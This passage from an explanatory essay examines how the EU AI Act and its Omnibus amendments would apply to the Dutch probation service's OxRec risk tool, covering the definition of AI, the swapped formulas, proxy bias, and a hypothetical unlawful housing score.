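The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. They also delay the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so a public body that launches a benefits algorithm in early 2027 does not yet need one under the Act.

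The Dutch inspectorate's August 2030 date for OxRec is still correct, because the Omnibus moved the other deadlines but not this one. But if a system's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027, the grace period ends and the provider must comply in full.

This creates an awkward incentive for the probation service, which the inspectorate has advised to retrain OxRec. If the service puts a retrained version into use before December 2027, it can probably wait until 2030 to meet most of the Act's requirements, whereas if it retrains the tool in 2028, they would probably apply at once. Early retraining would be welcome, but a service that missed the date might put off a needed improvement until 2030 to avoid the paperwork.

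The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid named only one duty that the service already had to meet, which was to train its staff in AI. The Omnibus has since softened that duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

These dates apply to OxRec only if the Act covers it. The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec was not AI because it does not continuously learn and adapt. The service had therefore taken no steps to prepare for the Act.

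That argument is weak because the Act does not require a system to adapt. Its definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce results such as predictions, and it says only that they "may" adapt after deployment. Most machine-learning systems in use do not adapt. Their developers train them once and then apply the resulting model to new cases, as happened with OxRec.

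The inspectors checked OxRec against each element of the definition. It runs on a computer, calculates a risk without human help once an officer has entered the answers, and produces a prediction. They judged that it also involves inference, the decisive element, because its developers had derived the parameters from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known. This is supervised machine learning, in which a computer finds the relationship between known characteristics and known outcomes.

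The Act prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely on the basis of profiling. OxRec resembled such a system at first sight, but the inspectors decided that the ban did not apply because an officer makes the final assessment and considers other information. Human control is therefore both a safeguard and what keeps the tool legal. If officers merely copied the score, the classification would be much harder to defend.

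In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, published in a Dutch law journal, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) examine which systems the AI Act covers. They find the inspectorate's reasoning persuasive at first sight but less certain than its report suggests. OxRec uses Cox regression, a method from the 1970s. People chose the characteristics and decided how to combine them, and the computer only calculated the weights. A neural network can do more, such as discovering that young people with many convictions form a separate group when no researcher had suggested it.

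However, this does not clearly separate statistics from machine learning. Naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, also calculates weights within a structure that people have chosen, and computer scientists normally call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues explain that the label depends partly on the academic discipline and the purpose. Researchers traditionally use statistics to explain relationships and machine learning to predict new cases, and the probation service uses OxRec to predict.

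The Commission's guidelines on the definition exempt simple predictions that a rule of thumb could match, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec does not fit this exemption, because the average for a similar group would not reproduce its results. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could define inference more narrowly.

The inspectorate's treatment of the three tools for sexual offences is harder to defend. It decided they were not AI because people had devised the rules. One of them, STATIC-99R, adds up points for ten facts, such as age and number of earlier convictions, and those points also come from statistical research on who reoffended. Bijlsma and colleagues think the exception for rules written by people was probably meant for simpler software, such as a program that sorts customers by what they bought.

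Under this distinction, OxRec, which its developers tested on Dutch data, would have to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and data, but two of the other tools would not, even though the inspectors found no Dutch validation for them. This could tempt an agency to replace a trained model with a cruder table of points. Canada avoids this problem by covering any system that makes or supports a decision about people, whatever technique it uses.

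A broad definition of AI could turn the Act into a law on statistics, affecting established methods in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one would exclude scores that can influence whether somebody goes to prison, in a field that the legislators listed as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Meanwhile, a draft Dutch law would make the Data Protection Authority the regulator for high-risk systems, and the authority's chair has already cited OxRec as an example of AI.

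The broad reading is better for tools like OxRec. A person whose sentence may depend on the score faces the same risk whichever department developed the method, and the Act's requirements concern problems that OxRec had.

### The swapped formulas and the proxies

If the Act had applied in full when the probation service introduced OxRec in 2018, the service would probably have been both provider and deployer, and would have assessed its own code. The Oxford researchers published the formulas, but the service put them into its own software for its own use.

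The duty most likely to have caught the swapped formulas is in Article 17, not Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 requires a quality management system with procedures for verifying the design and testing the software. A programmer following such a procedure would have compared a few of the software's answers with answers calculated from the published formulas. The article also requires a written division of responsibilities, which would have helped because nobody in particular was in charge of OxRec.

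Article 9 also requires testing, but what the tests reveal depends largely on the measure the provider chooses. In an invented example, 40 per cent of 500 people who have been detained reoffend, as do 20 per cent of 500 people who have not been detained. Because of a swap, the software predicts 35 and 25 per cent. The predicted and actual overall rates are both 30 per cent, so a test of the average misses the error. The estimates are each off by five percentage points, which shows up only when the groups are tested separately.

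Article 15 would have required the service to state OxRec's accuracy. The service could have quoted the score from the developers' Dutch study, which applied to correctly installed formulas. The documentation would have looked complete but described a different tool from the one officers were using. A regulator that read the documents but not the code might also have missed this.

Article 10 covers both the proxies and the Swedish data. It requires providers to consider the place and setting in which a system will operate, and to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To answer Van Dijck's objection, the service would have had to examine whether the neighbourhood score and income affected ethnic groups differently. Pointing out that the software had no question about ethnicity would not have been enough.

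To do that, it might have needed data on ethnicity, which European privacy law normally protects strictly. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, and the Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. This could help with the problem Dutch auditors had in 2021, when privacy rules left them without the data to check fairness. But the organisation may not share the data with other parties or give them access, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on the organisation's own tests, as the journalists in Amsterdam did.

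Finding a difference between groups would not settle whether OxRec may use the two variables. Article 10 requires "appropriate" measures against bias, but the framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights sets stricter conditions for using likely proxies. The Act would have required the service to produce much of the evidence. The test came from equality law, so the inspectorate did not have to wait until 2030 to apply it.

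### An unlawful purpose

Some of the red lines that the expert group dropped in 2019 are now bans in the Act. It prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Systems that talk to people generally have to make clear that they are AI. The Act does not cover military uses, so autonomous weapons remain outside it. Regulators can object to a banned use because of its purpose, however accurate the software is.

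The housing agency's policy is not on that list, even if the housing statute requires an investigation before any suspension. Most of the provider's duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider defines. The contractor could describe the purpose as selecting 500 households for suspension, then supply representative data, careful documentation and robust software for that purpose.

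The agency's fundamental rights impact assessment offers a better chance of catching the legal defect, because an official who describes the harm to households might notice that the agency has no power to inflict it. But the official does not have to name the statute that authorises the decision, and Australian officials who knew about a legal defect had left it out of a document.

Article 82 goes further than the other duties. The European Commission's *Article 82* summarises it as a power to require corrective measures when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or the public interest. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*, the regulator must consult the relevant national rights body. The provision is valuable because it shows legislators accepted that a compliant system can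 still be harmful.

A regulator might use Article 82 against the housing score, for example because the suspensions threaten people's right to social assistance. It would first need a reason to investigate, and it would have to treat the agency's misreading of a national housing statute as a risk to rights or to the public interest. No court has decided whether the article covers such a misreading. Product regulators are used to ordering repairs, but nothing in this software needs fixing. An administrative judge could simply hold that the agency had no power to suspend the payments.

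The Act could help the household bring that case. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. If the agency replied in writing that it had stopped a payment because of a score, before any investigator had visited, a lawyer would have most of the argument.

Robodebt's victims would not have had even this right, because officials wrote its averaging rule themselves and the Act excludes software that only carries out such rules. A European version of the scheme would have been high-risk if it had used a trained model to estimate fortnightly income. Its developers would then have had to explain why annual pay was a good measure of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and Article 10 might have stopped the scheme for poor validity before anyone asked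 whether it was legal.
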